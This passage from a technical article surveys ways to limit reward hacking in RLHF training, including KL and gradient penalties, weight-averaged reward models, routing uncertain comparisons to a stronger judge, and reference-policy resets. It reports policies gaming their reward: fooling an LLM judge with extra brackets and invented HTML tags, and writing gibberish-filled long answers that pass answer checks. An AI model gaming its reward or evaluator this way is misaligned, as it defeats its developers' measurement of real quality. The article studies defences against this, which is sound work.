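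*DAPO* found that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, which a check of the final answer does not detect. It changed how much weight long responses get in training and added a penalty for excessive length. A KL penalty gives some general protection against this kind of damage.

### A learned judge in place of the rule

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, removed the KL penalty with both kinds of reward when training Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics problems. In one set of runs, a program checked the answers. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model saw the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. The table shows percentage accuracy on new problems.

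| Limit during training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The gradient penalty discourages the policy from settling where a small change in its weights would greatly change its average score. The idea is that exploits are often narrow peaks in the score.

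When the program gave the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger one's. When the judge gave the reward, the larger model became almost useless if nothing limited its training. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge had the correct answer. A reward model for open-ended writing has no correct answer to compare against. The success of *DAPO* is therefore a poor reason to drop the KL term when the reward is learned.

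Developers can drop the penalty if something else restrains the policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that the scores for each prompt may be wrong by a total of up to δ. Its method finds the policy whose score falls short of the best possible policy's by the least in the worst case. If two responses score 3 and 2 and δ is 2, this policy gives the first a probability of 75%.

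In simulations with no explicit KL penalty, this method reached a peak gold score of 1.43. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares responses to the same prompt, reached 1.27. A more pessimistic method, which maximized the worst-case reward itself, reached only 0.79. The method that reached 1.43 sets δ partly from how far the policy has drifted, so δ doesn't measure how much evidence supports a particular score.

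### What developers report

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general overview, still describes a KL penalty as typical when the reward is learned. Practice varies more when a rule can check the reward. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for such tasks, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. The developers of Mellum2 avoided a learned reward. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could check every training prompt, so they didn't need a reward model whose noise might dominate training.

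Google used both kinds of reward for Gemma 3, a family of open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists rewards from models trained on human feedback, from the results of running code, and from known answers to mathematics problems. Google averaged the weights of the reward models.

The report's description of this training mentions neither a KL weight nor an uncertainty penalty. The description is only a few sentences long and refers to earlier papers for the algorithms, so Google may still have used either one. *DAPO* similarly complains that the developers of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 left out important training details.

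*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on a model for corporate use, directly compares remedies for poor responses that still passed a program's check for following formal instructions. The developers tried a stronger KL penalty, length penalties, a language model as judge, and a reward-model penalty with a separate threshold for each prompt. The reward-model penalty gave the best results on an instruction-following test. The developers set each threshold at the average score of eight answers from a much larger model.

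The threshold depends on how highly the larger model's answers score, so this isn't an uncertainty penalty.

### Averaging weights

The method Google adapted for Gemma 3 comes from *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024). *WARM* trains several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders, settings and starting checkpoints. It then averages their weights into a single reward model, which takes no more memory or compute to run than one of the originals.

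Averaging the weights of reward models works because their shared pretraining keeps them similar enough. The combined model is usually at least as accurate as the originals are on average. Averaging unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense, so this method can't combine models from separate pretraining runs, even though using separate runs made the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues more diverse.

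Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer network to explain why averaging weights can work better than averaging scores. In this network, each training run learns a certain feature with probability p. The first layer detects the feature, and the second determines how much it counts.

- Averaging the scores of many models gives the feature a weight of p.
- Averaging their weights gives it p in each layer, so its total weight is p².

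If one run in five learns a quirk, the first method reduces the quirk's influence to 20% and the second reduces it to 4%. Neither method reduces the influence of a preference for long answers if every run learns it.

In an experiment on summaries, a policy trained with the average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. The same language model labelled the comparisons and judged the results, so this test couldn't detect that model's biases. The runs also used a KL penalty, and its best weight was lower with the averaged model. Averaging therefore let the policy drift further while still improving, as ensembles had in other studies. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimization further but didn't raise peak performance.

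The averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize. Hahami and colleagues describe this as trading information about the distribution of rewards for robustness. Losing the penalty may matter little, since penalizing disagreement added little to plain averaging in the experiments with human labels. Developers could keep the original models and occasionally use them to score a sample of the policy's responses, which would show whether disagreement was rising without running every model on every response.

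### Asking a stronger evaluator

Uncertainty can also tell developers which responses to check more carefully. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, do this during training:

1. An 8-billion-parameter preference model compares two responses to a prompt and estimates its uncertainty.
2. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before answering, makes the comparison instead.
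3. The algorithm averages each response's lead over the others to decide whether to make that response more likely.

The uncertainty estimate is √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), where φ contains features of the pair, λ is a constant, and Σ is small in directions that the training comparisons cover well. This is similar to the posterior methods for a reward model's last layer. Because the model compares pairs, its estimate doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero point. Xu and colleagues don't send a pair to a stronger judge merely because the prediction is near 50%, since people may disagree about the pair and the stronger judge might add little.

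They first tested the method on two collections of comparisons with known answers. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Test | No judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Same number sent at random | All pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 42.5% sent | 87.3 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench, 44.1% sent | 68.0 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 88.1 |

On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs produced 69% of the gain from sending them all. Uncertainty was therefore a useful guide to where the preference model needed help, but sending only the most uncertain pairs missed nearly a third of the possible gain.

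The benefit was smaller in policy training. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, was 28.1% without the judge and 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs. Sending the judge a similar number of randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5%. But sending it only 6% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, worse than using no judge, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

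Unlike a penalty, routing uncertain responses to a judge can reward an unfamiliar response that turns out to be good. But it can't catch mistakes that the reward model makes confidently. If developers route by ensemble disagreement, errors that all the members share will never reach the judge. Many of the judge's calls will also be wasted on responses the ensemble scored correctly, because disagreement is only weakly linked to error.

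### Retraining on the new judgments

Routing alone doesn't improve the preference model. If the policy writes the same kind of response later, the model will be just as uncertain, and the response will go to the judge again. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the judge's verdicts to the training data, or sending the most uncertain responses to people, but they tested neither.

Retraining would loosen the limit on drift as evidence accumulates. The earlier example of a distance-based penalty had 400 labelled responses of a common kind and four of a rare kind. If b = 4, the penalties are 0.2 and 1.8, so a rare response that scores 1 point higher than a common one is 0.6 points behind after the penalties. If people label 95 more rare responses and the score doesn't change, the penalty on that kind falls to 0.4, which puts the rare response 0.8 points ahead.

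If people dislike the new responses, retraining should lower their score instead. Either way, the evidence changes the policy's incentives. A KL penalty would stay the same unless the developer chose a smaller β.

Retraining the reward model takes a lot of labor because people have to keep labelling responses as the policy changes. Having a stronger model label them saves labor, but extends the validated region only where that model's verdicts match human judgment. It's also unclear how best to choose which responses to label. Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by how much reward models disagreed was no better than choosing at random, while Bukharin and colleagues kept the policy improving for longer by retraining the reward model on exploits they had searched for.

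### Resetting the reference policy

Developers can also move the limit without collecting any judgments, by periodically resetting the reference policy to the current policy. If each round reaches the best policy for its penalty, then

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

After i rounds, the result is the same as using a penalty of weight β/i from the start. Ten rounds with β = 1 therefore give a one-point error as much influence as it would have with β = 0.1, even though nobody has learned anything new about the response.

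Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless found that resets often improved results. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and used a gold model to compare the summaries with reference summaries. The table shows percentage win rates.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed KL penalty | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| KL penalty with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

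With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, none of the fixed values of β tested matched the resets, although according to the algebra a smaller β should work just as well. This is better evidence than the earlier single-seed experiment with resets, in which loosening the KL penalty had also helped.

Ackermann and colleagues think the difference comes from the path that training takes. If training runs long enough between resets, the policy tends to settle where small changes to its weights barely affect the score. In one run, the reward model's error on the policy's current responses fell as the policy settled. The reward model hadn't changed, so the policy must have moved towards responses that the reward model scored more accurately.

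Resets worked less well on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preference labels and judged the results. The table again shows percentage win rates against reference responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
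| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The gradient penalty performed best at every size, and it used neither a reference policy nor an uncertainty estimate. Ackermann and colleagues used the judged win rate to tune the strength of each method and to decide when to stop training, so every method benefited from an evaluator outside the reward model.

Both resets and the gradient penalty rely on exploits being narrow peaks in the score. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient penalty could favor a broad region where the reward is wrong, though they didn't see this happen. If a reward model overrates every response in one style by the same amount, small changes within that style won't affect the score much. The policy could settle on that style, and developers would need new judgments of those responses to find the error.
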